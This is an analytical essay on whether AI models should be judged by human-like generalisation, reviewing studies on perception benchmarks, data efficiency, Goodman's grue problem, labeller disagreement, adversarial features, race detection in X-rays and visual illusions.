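The newest tests use open-ended questions about ordinary pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about photographs and silent videos in which the answer isn't directly visible, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man stopped chasing a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, or 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures. With tools to re-examine the material, it got 59.3% on a subset of the questions.

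The researchers attributed 53% of the models' failures to misreading what was visible, 41% to missing what the scene implied, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. Perception was also models' main weakness in *Humanity's First Exam*.

The way the researchers chose the questions partly explains the human score. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 522 passed three rounds of review, which removed any question whose answer the reviewers disagreed about. People will naturally do well on those that remain, so the 93.1% doesn't mean that people read 93% of everyday situations correctly. O is the reviewers' shared opinion, and Guo and colleagues treat the questions about feelings and intentions as a test of agreement with annotators, not of the truth about the people shown. But the review rules didn't favour questions that models fail, so a gap of almost 40 points is still good evidence of a real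 difference.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) can't support that kind of comparison. The researchers kept only questions that three people all answered correctly, then removed those that models already handled well. The first step puts human scores near 100%, and the second lowers the models' scores. The best model, again GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the 2,876 questions, but no model solved more than 27.5% of those that required counting.

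The scoring was lenient to the models, since one right answer in three tries was enough. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single try could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to its score of 65.6%. It would be about 30% if the model had the same chance p of answering each question correctly on every independent try, because it would then solve 1 − (1 − p)³ of the questions. It would be 65.6% if the model gave the same answer to a question every time.

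### What makes a comparison fair

A nervous student may fail an exam on a subject she knows well, and a cheat may pass one on a subject he doesn't know. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), citing the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 account of the distinction, defines competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how close the behaviour comes to that standard in the actual test.

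Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers apply this distinction in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model used a trick when it does well, but tend to conclude that it lacks the ability when it does badly. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit *auxiliary oversight*, because it overlooks obstacles unrelated to that ability.

Unequal instructions are one obstacle to comparing models with people. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those given to people.

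Results also depend on how the model is tested. Hu and Frank (2024) asked models which of two sentences was better English, and also checked which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, so a model can be sensitive to grammar and still be bad at answering questions about it. Some models also fail a problem when they must answer immediately but solve it with more steps of computation.

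It isn't always clear what counts as an obstacle. Webb and colleagues found that language models were good at letter puzzles, such as working out what happens to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that solving the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet. Whether the models failed at analogy depends on whether one regards counting as part of it. A good test would remove the counting and keep the analogy the same.

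The picture experiments raise the same issues. Showing people a picture for a fifth of a second puts them in roughly the position of a network that processes each picture once. This is sensible for comparing how people and networks see, but it is little help in judging whether a model could replace a radiologist, who can look for as long as she likes. Practice was also unequal, because the networks that beat people on noisy pictures in 2018 had trained on the same kind of noise and the people had not.

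A comparison can also go wrong by overestimating people. In Xu and colleagues' data, people did no better than chance under 11 of 65 distortions. Someone who assumed that people recognise objects in any conditions would have blamed models for failures that people share. Millière and Rathkopf cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's point that adding a bias against models doesn't correct a bias in their favour, and overestimating people would add such a bias. Testing people on the same items as the models avoids this problem.

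The other bias they name is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a model's success because it doesn't work the way people do. Suppose a model has learnt a general method of addition that no human uses. If it gets new sums right, it can add, unlike a model that has merely memorised a table of sums. Whether a model can add depends on how general its method is. Similarly, low error consistency shows that a model gets different examples wrong from the ones people do, but this alone doesn't make it worse.

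There is a case for judging language models against human thinking, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point for research, but reject it as a condition that a model must meet before anyone credits it with an ability. This seems right for deciding what a model can do. They leave aside whether we should *want* it to generalise as people do.

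### How much experience people bring

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever*, he meant that people learn from far fewer examples, even in mathematics and programming, for which evolution can hardly have prepared them. He also meant that models that excel in tests get stuck on simple jobs. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

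These complaints are separate, since a learner may need a great many examples and still generalise well from them. The best models of 2021 did roughly this with distorted pictures. The everyday scenes support Sutskever's second complaint better, though models are improving quickly on those too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%.

AI models train on far more data than people learn from. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but self-driving systems train on billions of miles. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), at least 100,000 times as many.

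A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argues that such comparisons aren't like for like, because the teenager has already spent almost two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) shows how much such knowledge helps. They altered a simple video game so that players could no longer tell by sight what was a ladder, a monster or a key. With the main visual cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish the game, compared with less than two for the original. Hiding most of these cues hardly affected a learning program on a similar game, because it had no prior knowledge of what the objects were.

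The author also points to EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict what will happen in a game and plans ahead. After about two hours of play per game, its average score across a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, though it did badly on some games with rare rewards. The brain's size may matter too, because larger networks generally need less data to reach the same error.

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes agrees in the comments that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving company's data, but he thinks a fair comparison would still favour people. In his version, a learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. He argues that no known general-purpose program would then drive like a person, because companies would otherwise have taken this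 much easier route. The post's author estimates a chance of about 60% that a much larger version of EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person, but assumes about two years of varied driving experience, far more than Byrnes's 30 hours.

Byrnes also doubts that the quantity of sensory data explains human learning. He estimates that more than 99% of this data is visual, yet people born blind are just as capable as others, except at tasks that need sight. This is a strong argument against the importance of quantity, but a weaker one against the idea that the *kind* of experience matters, since a blind child still handles things and finds out what happens.

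Some experiments with AI support that idea. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes a study led by Felix Hill in which simulated agents learnt the same phrases in different settings and then had to understand new combinations. Agents that could move around in a three-dimensional world got all of them right, while agents that had learnt from still images did much worse. But the essay reports little evidence from controlled experiments that such experience improves language models on tests that involve only language.

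*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews growing evidence that language models can learn the nested structure of sentences from about as much text as a child encounters. The 100,000-fold difference in the amount of text may therefore matter little for learning grammar, although it may matter a great deal for knowledge of the world.

Sutskever is probably right that models generalise "dramatically worse" than people when learning a new practical skill, where even his critics allow the machine more practice than a person needs. But the claim is too broad for generalisation as a whole. It doesn't hold for nested sentences or briefly glimpsed pictures, and much of the difference in how much data models and people need reflects what people already know before their data is counted.

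A cleaner test would give people and models a few examples of a rule that is new to both, as Tenenbaum's number game did for people. The ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, are meant to be such a test. But one reader of the LessWrong post, citing the paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, objects that people's existing habits help them even on these puzzles. Someone who has spent years looking at objects sees a shape in the grid at once, while a model that receives the grid as a string of numbers first has to discover that there is a shape.

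## The argument for using human generalisation as the standard

Experiments can measure how closely a model's generalisation resembles a person's, but they can't settle whether it *should*. The view that it should, with human generalisation as the reference O, is the **human standard**. One can state the case for it as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training data alone don't settle which generalisation is right.
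2. People make AI systems to be useful to people, so the reference should be what people want from the task.
3. How people generalise is good evidence of what they want.

Therefore, we should judge models by human generalisation.

The premises are all plausible, but each supports something weaker than the conclusion needs.

### What the data leave open

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to argue for something like the first premise. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, defines it with a date in 2000. In a version with a future date, something is grue if it is green and someone first observes it before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then.

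Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. People examined all of them before 2030, so they are all grue too. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations lead to different predictions about the first new emerald that a miner digs up in 2030. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. This doesn't require any emerald to change colour, because the definition of grue depends on when someone first examines the stone.

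The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule the word out, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists the date among several attempts to explain what is wrong with "grue". Suppose some people grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things first observed before 2030 and green things first observed later. To explain "green" to them, we would have to say "grue if first observed before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so our word would seem to them to depend on a date.

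Cohnitz and Rossberg (2024) draw the lesson that learning from experience requires a distinction between predicates we can extend to new cases and those we can't. The observed emeralds don't supply that distinction. Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, on which we may rely on "green" because people have used it in many predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue" in any. (Linguists use "entrenchment" for a different idea about how children learn verbs.) Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, says this solution has received surprisingly little attention. It comes close to the human standard, since whether a generalisation is legitimate depends partly on how people have generalised before. However, people can use a category for centuries and still be misled by it, as sailors were when they counted whales as fish.

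A related result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Ilievski and colleagues summarise as saying that statistical learners without prior knowledge all generalise equally well when averaged over every possible distribution of data. Suppose, for example, that mushrooms differ only in whether they have a glossy cap, white gills and a ring on the stem, which makes eight kinds, and that the training data cover six of them. There are four ways to label the other two kinds as edible or poisonous. Whatever an app predicts for them, it will be right about both under one labelling, about one under two labellings, and about neither under the fourth. Every app therefore has an average accuracy of 50% on these two kinds.

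An experienced forager would also average 50%. The theorem therefore supports the first premise but gives no reason to prefer human generalisation to any other kind.

A natural reply is that a learner only needs to generalise well in our world, not on average across all possible worlds. Mushrooms of the same species share most of their chemistry, so a mushroom that closely resembles several poisonous ones is probably poisonous too. A learner that assumes this will usually beat one that doesn't, as we can confirm by testing both on new mushrooms. Ilievski and colleagues suggest that people can learn from so few examples because evolution, experience or both have given them strong assumptions about nature and human behaviour. If so, those assumptions work well because they fit the world, and a model whose assumptions fitted it better would generalise better than we do.

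Past success doesn't strictly prove anything about the future, since a method that has always worked might work only until 2030. *The new riddle of induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers Goodman by taking as background knowledge that evolution produced human beings. When a reader called this circular, its author replied that evolution was a premise of the argument, not its conclusion. The reader has a point, because we know about evolution only by generalising from evidence. But anyone who doubts generalisation this thoroughly must also doubt human generalisation, so the problem doesn't favour people over models.

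Results can't settle what the task is. Some mushrooms are harmless unless one drinks alcohol with them. Chemists can find out exactly what such a mushroom does to the body, but the developers still have to decide whether their app should call it edible, which depends on what the users want to know. The first premise therefore covers both gaps in the training data about facts, which more observation can fill, at least in principle, and gaps about what the task is, which people have to decide.

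### What people want from a model

Ilievski and colleagues move too quickly from the value of models to their users to the conclusion that models should be judged against human abilities. People also build dishwashers for human users, but nobody judges a dishwasher by how closely it imitates a person washing dishes by hand. A product's usefulness to people is a reason to judge it by what they want from it, as the second premise says, but they may not want it to imitate them.

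Ilievski and colleagues qualify their view in a way that makes it more plausible. They think people and AI can work together well if the model's results match human concepts, even if it reaches them by a different process. They also point out that a model can act on our preferences without having abilities like ours. The process matters when the results conflict. In their example, a model predicts one type of tumour and the doctor diagnoses another. The two answers alone don't show which is wrong, so the doctor needs to know what the model based its prediction on, in terms she can compare with her own reasons.

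The tumour example also suggests why we might not want results to match every time. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they make the same mistakes, both are wrong 10% of the time, and no disagreement alerts them to the errors. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, and they disagree on 18% of the questions, so they know which ones to check again. A model that generalised exactly like the doctor would be useless as a second opinion. Ilievski and colleagues themselves want people and machines to make up for each other's weaknesses, but they concede that in many fields teams of people and AI still do worse than the better of the two alone.

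People often want a correct answer and don't care whether it is human-like. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) separate these aims in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. A *human-level* system gets as many answers right as people do, by whatever means. A *human-like* system also shares people's pattern of errors, doubts and disagreements, and might be less accurate overall. For tasks such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures, they think copying human errors may be counterproductive.

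They also argue that human-like behaviour is useful. People who work with a system need to predict what it will do, and this is easier if it behaves roughly as a person would. A driver behind an automated car is safer if the car brakes where a human driver would. Researchers who use models to simulate survey participants need the models to make human mistakes, because a simulation without them would represent the public poorly. The second premise is well supported, but in both cases human likeness matters because of what somebody wants to do with the system. O therefore depends on the purpose, and only some purposes call for human-like generalisation.

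### When human judgement is evidence

The third premise is strongest when people know what they want but can't write it down. Suppose a farmer wants a program that finds photographs of cows. He would struggle to define "cow" in a way that covers every picture, but he can look at a calf, a bison or a plastic cow and decide whether it counts. His decisions about new cases are better evidence of what he wants than any instructions he could have written beforehand.

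For some tasks, human judgement is more than evidence. Whether a joke is funny depends on how people respond to it, so a model that predicted those responses perfectly would have nothing left to learn about the matter. Ying and colleagues argue that human likeness is especially important for subjective judgements of this kind, including those about manners and morality. (Morality is the most debatable of these, because many people think that a whole society can be wrong about it.)

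The premise is weakest for questions of fact. A forager who calls a poisonous lookalike edible wants to avoid being poisoned, not to have the app agree with her. Her judgement is poor evidence of which answer would keep her safe. The kinds of human error that psychologists have documented cause the same problem whenever people are mistaken about how to reach a goal.

### Whose judgement

Even for subjective tasks, there may be no single answer that people would give. Ying and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks about subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and what other people believe. Every question in these benchmarks has one official answer. The researchers took 30 questions from each benchmark and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people recruited online. Participants moved a slider between 0 and 100 for each option instead of choosing one, then used another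 slider to rate their confidence.

On average, the responses matched the official answers 69.7% of the time, ranging from 88% for simple ethical questions to 45% for judging whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. For example, the official label for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

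A 70% match could arise if seven people in ten agreed with every label, so that the labels always reflected the majority view. It could also arise if everyone agreed with 70% of the labels and rejected the rest. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that 30% of the labels are wrong. For the supportive remarks, the average match is below 50%, so some labels must contradict most of the participants. A model that scored 100% on that benchmark would be less human-like than one that made some mistakes.

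Benchmark makers often settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote, which can exclude the views of whole groups. Suppose 80% of labellers consider a joke about a minority harmless, and the 20% who belong to that minority find it insulting. The label will be "harmless". If the same people label a thousand such jokes and split the same way each time, none of the labels will reflect the minority's view, and a model that the minority considers wrong on every joke will get a perfect score. People who were never recruited as labellers have even less influence.

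Averaging the answers can also produce a view that nobody holds. Ying and colleagues give the example of the famous photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Averaging their answers would make people seem very uncertain about the colours, although nearly everyone was sure. Ying and colleagues found similar splits on some questions about irony, where answers clustered at both ends of the scale and participants reported high confidence.

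The same person may also call a remark harmless, learn why it upset somebody, and then judge similar remarks differently. Goodman described a method for such cases that philosophers later named "reflective equilibrium", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* notes. One adjusts general rules and particular judgements to fit each other until they agree. If O is what people would answer after doing this, it describes how they would like to generalise rather than how they actually do.

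Models can influence these changes. Ilievski and colleagues observe that human intentions can change and aren't always well formed, and that the information an AI system provides may alter them. A developer can make f(x) equal O(x) by improving f, but if O is whatever users currently think, a model could produce the same match by persuading them. For example, a news recommender might predict its readers' tastes perfectly after narrowing them. A defender of the human standard therefore has to specify which judgements count before the model can affect them.

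### Distributions and experts

Ying and colleagues recommend that researchers keep the whole spread of human answers instead of reducing it to one label. A model's answers then count as human-like if they are spread in the same way. One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(k) × ln(p(k)/q(k))

where p(k) is the share of people who give answer k and q(k) is the model's share. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose 60% of people take a remark as ironic and 40% take it literally. A model that divides its answers 55 to 45 has a divergence of about 0.005, while one that divides them 95 to 5 has a divergence of about 0.56. Comparing only the most common answers would show no difference between them.

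There is some evidence that training on the full spread of human labels also helps models generalise. Ying and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Peterson and others, who collected many people's labels for each of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. Classifiers trained on the spread of labels did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures and were more robust to adversarial changes than classifiers trained on the majority label. This makes sense because the spread contains information that a single label discards. If a fifth of people think a blurry cat is a dog, the picture probably looks somewhat like a dog.

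The distribution of human judgements is the right target for a model that simulates a population or reports how people disagree. It is less useful when the model has to act, since a moderator must either remove a remark or leave it up. For questions of fact, matching the distribution can be dangerous. If 40% of people mistake a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, an app that matched the distribution would recommend eating it 40% of the time.

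For facts, the better reply is to ask experts. A mycologist's labels are usually much more accurate than the public's. But we trust mycologists because their identifications hold up when somebody tests the mushroom's DNA or eats it, so we are choosing the experts by something other than human judgement. A defender of the human standard can still say that experts are people and that their generalisation is the best available. The standard then becomes "generalise like whoever is most often right", which depends on a separate way to tell who is right. Humour and manners have no comparable test, and people may dispute who the experts are.

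### Whether human-like models generalise better

The human standard also has a practical justification that doesn't depend on the premises. If models generalise better when they resemble people, developers have a reason to aim for that resemblance whatever O is.

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) starts from the idea that two minds can learn from each other only if they see the world in similar ways. In its example, a modern chemist demonstrates a reaction to a sixteenth-century alchemist. The alchemist knows the materials well, but he groups them so differently from the chemist that he would probably learn little from a few demonstrations.

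To make this precise, they imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog than like a cat?" Each answer tells the student roughly where the object belongs among the things he knows. Let ε be the share of such questions on which the student's own way of organising things would give the opposite answer. The useful information in each of the teacher's answers is then

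C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. If they never disagree, C is 1. If they disagree on 10% of the questions, C is about 0.53, so the student needs almost twice as many answers. At 50% the answers carry no information and no number of them is enough. But at 90%, C is about 0.53 again, because a student who knows that the answers are usually reversed for him can simply turn them round. Plotted against similarity, the ability to learn from few examples should therefore form a U.

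They looked for this pattern in 491 image models. They measured how human-like each model was by comparing its similarities between pictures with more than 425,000 human judgements. They then measured few-shot learning (learning new categories from a handful of labelled examples) and accuracy on three difficult collections of pictures. The table shows average accuracy on those collections for the five most human-like models, the five closest to the average and the five least human-like, by one of their three measures of similarity.

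| Pictures | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that mislead most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and similar | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The most human-like models also did best at few-shot learning, and the least human-like again did better than those in the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human likeness is often sufficient but not necessary for good generalisation. They add that making a model that is unlike humans slightly more human-like could make it worse by moving it towards the bottom of the U.

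The data match the theory less closely than they appear to. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% disagreement, and the rise on the far side comes from students who disagree with the teacher more than half the time. A real model that is unlike people presumably disagrees with them about half the time, as it would if its similarities were unrelated to theirs. In the statistical test, the bottom of the U was also set at the average model's similarity to people, which need not correspond to 50% disagreement. The models' design may instead explain part of the pattern. All the models from one family, BEiT, were very unlike people and good at few-shot learning, so a few such families could produce the left side of the U.

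Similarity to people accounted for about 20% of the differences in how well models learned from a single example per category. That is a lot for one factor, but this was a correlation among existing models, and whatever made a model human-like may also have made it good at learning this way. The correlation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

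### Training models on human similarity judgements

A better test is to make the same model more human-like and see whether it improves. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this with several image models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They thought models capture fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, better than broad ones. A dog and a fish look very different, but people group them as animals. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Such a model is liable to overgeneralise from a lizard to a leaf and undergeneralise from a lizard to a dog.

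They began with an existing collection of millions of human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one that fits least. The training had three steps:

1. They adjusted a large image model, the "teacher", so that its similarities reproduced people's choices and also how uncertain those choices were. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and people's own disagreements limit the best possible score to about 67%.
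2. They had the teacher judge ten million new sets of three photographs from ImageNet. Two photographs in each set came from a group that the teacher considered similar, and the third came from another group.
3. They fine-tuned other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities as the teacher for which two pictures belong together. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

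The student models became much more human-like. On new sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, each model had matched the majority's choice at most 57% of the time before, and each matched it at least 66% of the time afterwards. A single person matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time. The models could exceed this because a majority vote evens out individual quirks.

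The students also generalised better. When they learned categories from one labelled picture per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It rose for every model on tests with a deliberate distribution shift, such as learning "dog" from some breeds and recognising it in others. On photographs that mislead most models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The *human* judgements may account for only part of this improvement. A preprint of the same study, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), reports a control experiment in which the students learnt from a teacher that had not been adjusted to match people. They still improved a great deal at learning from one example. The human data added a consistent but small gain, so most of the benefit came from copying a stronger model. The human data may matter more for distribution shifts, since even the teacher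 improved on those tests when the researchers trained it on its own judgements, and some students did better than the teacher.

Another experiment in the preprint trained students directly on the human answers, without a teacher. This almost always made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example than before any extra training. The human answers covered only 1,854 pictures, and the students seem to have overfitted to them. Even the full method slightly harmed one strong family of models on blurred or noisy pictures and on artistic renditions, and it did little or nothing for a newer model on unusual pictures. As models improve by other means, they may have less to gain from human similarity judgements.

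Human likeness and good generalisation may go together partly because both come from the structure of the visual world. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that they had learnt many of the same features of natural images. These shared features also best matched activity in the human brain, and fewer than ten of them per network were enough to preserve most of that network's resemblance to the brain. Nobody had trained the networks to learn the same features, so the most likely explanation is that these features are useful for representing natural images in any visual system, whether biological or artificial.

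If that is right, human judgements help because they contain information about the world that a model hasn't yet extracted from its own data, and human likeness is a useful aid rather than the goal. The way researchers measured success also supports this view. Muttenthaler and colleagues present better accuracy as a benefit in addition to human likeness, and they doubt that perfect agreement with people is always desirable, because human judgement has its own flaws and contradictions.

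The tests also favoured human likeness. They used categories that people invented, such as "dog", "furniture" and "animal", so a model that organises the world as we do starts with an advantage. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that their study assumes tasks that people designed or can easily solve. For problems such as protein folding, they would want models to match the laws of physics instead. A developer who wants a model to sort photographs into human categories therefore has good reason to try human similarity judgements as training data. But these experiments give the developer no reason to keep the model humanlike if making it less so would improve its accuracy on the photographs.

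## Cases against the human standard, and other standards

A photograph may contain useful patterns that people can't see. A model that uses them could become more accurate but less human-like, and by the human standard it would then seem worse than a less accurate model.

### Patterns people can't see

Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier call a dog a cat, as in the sensitivity-based adversarial examples described earlier. Researchers had tended to blame these errors on accidents of the training data or the odd geometry of spaces with many dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes often add patterns that people don't perceive but that are real evidence of a cat.

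Here, a feature is any number that can be computed from an image x, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. The label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature g is useful if the average of y × g(x) is above zero, meaning g tends to be higher for cats. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when someone changes every image, within a fixed limit, to make y × g(x) as low as possible.

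Suppose a feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If a change within the limit can shift it by at most 0.1, the worst-case average for cats is 0.9 and the feature is robust. If a change can shift it by 3, the worst-case average for cats is −2, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether models learn from features of the second kind. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". In one version they chose the new class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as always changing "dog" to "cat". They trained new models on these data and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

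| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a model that learnt from what people see in these photographs would learn to label things that look like dogs as cats, and so get ordinary dogs wrong. The model must have learnt a good deal from the invisible changes, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs.

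Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because a pattern is insignificant only by a human idea of similarity. They accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that one such cause is networks storing more features than they have neurons.

"Cat" is still the wrong answer for the altered dog, because there was a dog in front of the camera. The classifier therefore undergeneralises, whether O is a person or the animal itself. A defender of the human standard can add that it applies to a model's answers, not to the evidence behind them, and that in ordinary photographs the invisible patterns help the model give the answers people would give. I think this reply works, but it gives up a stricter version of the standard, under which models should ignore whatever people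 can't see.

The reply also relies on people being able to recognise a dog. Nobody can look at a chain of amino acids and see how the protein will fold, so if a model predicts the fold from patterns that scientists don't understand, human judgement can't confirm the answer. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether science should rely on such patterns. He points out that a useful pattern may be an artefact, something the method of observation produces, rather than signal or noise.

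A lens flare, for example, shows where the light was, but it comes from the camera and was never part of the scene. Buckner also describes a forest on his cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. During his time there, the migraine predicted the forest perfectly but was not a feature of it. Success on new data therefore can't rule out that a pattern is an artefact. But a pattern isn't an artefact just because humans can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see markings on each other's feathers where we see only a uniform, dull colour.

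Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether different methods find the same pattern, and intervening on the pattern to see what changes. For example, if altering a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folded, the pattern would be more than an artefact.

There is some evidence of the second kind for the invisible patterns in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled data. Another network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learnt most from this data, which suggests that different networks use the same patterns. But networks have a lot in common, so they might share an artefact too.

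Buckner thinks whether something is an artefact depends partly on one's purpose. A film director, for example, may want lens flares. A defender of the human standard can fairly say that people set the purpose, but people still need experiments to find out whether a pattern serves it.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a racial group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. On X-rays from datasets not used in training, the networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

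The researchers couldn't work out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave only about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference, and one ninth of the image was usually enough. The networks still did well after a filter removed any anatomy that a person could make out.

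If O is the race in the patient's record, the networks generalise correctly and the doctors can't do the task. The result also held at other hospitals, so it isn't specific to one scanner. For heart ultrasound, however, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate, didn't carry over well, and seemed to come from other differences between the groups of patients.

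A correct generalisation can still be unwelcome in medical diagnosis. Suppose a hospital's records show a lung disease in 30% of patients from group A and 10% of those from group B, and a certain shadow is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. A model that can recognise the group will estimate a 63% chance of disease for a patient from A with the shadow (odds of 3/7 × 4) and 31% for one from B (odds of 1/9 × 4). If both patients are ill and the model reports the disease only when its estimate is above 50%, it undergeneralises by missing the patient from B.

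If the disease really is three times as common in group A, using the group makes the model more accurate on average, as using the town did for the borrowers earlier. But the records may show that difference only because the hospital tested fewer people from group B. The model would then miss cases in group B too, and a test against the hospital's records would count those misses as correct answers.

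Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. Their own experiments suggest how these errors could arise but don't show that they arose that way.

A defender of the human standard can reply that people have to decide which differences a diagnosis may depend on, and that a model which uses race against their wishes has failed by that standard. This seems right, but human *perception* is still nearly useless as a check, because a radiologist who reviews the model's diagnoses one at a time can't see race in the images and so can't notice its influence. Someone has to compare the model's errors between groups, using a better source than the hospital's records. Developers can also try to weaken the shortcut. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training on altered copies of the images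 made models fairer and less able to detect race.

### Illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) tested leading models on ten types of visual illusion for which other researchers had recorded answers from 256 people. The illusion effect is the error rate when the surroundings mislead minus the error rate when they help. Claude Opus 5.5 showed 1% of the human effect, GPT-6 Sol 8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. If people erred on 40% of the misleading pictures and 5% of the helpful ones, GPT-6 Sol's error rates would differ by about 3 points instead of 35.

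Let x be two lines without fins and x′ the same lines with fins. A ruler shows the same line to be longer in both, but people often change their answer about which is longer when the fins are added. If O is the ruler's measurement, people undergeneralise and the models mostly don't. If O is people's answers, the models overgeneralise because they ignore the fins.

Nobody would want a model that measures road markings or tumours to learn this mistake. A defender of the human standard will say that people don't want to make it either, since they give up their first answer when they see the ruler, and that the standard should be what people judge after checking. But checking here means accepting the ruler's result, so human judgement adds nothing to it.

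First impressions do matter to a designer who wants to know how a sign will look. Even then, the model needn't be susceptible to illusions itself. When Chen prompted the same models to estimate what share of adults would choose each answer, their estimates showed 65% to 85% of the human effect. But the estimates were badly wrong for some illusions. Those from Gemini and GPT-6 Sol showed almost no effect for the Poggendorff illusion, which strongly misleads people.

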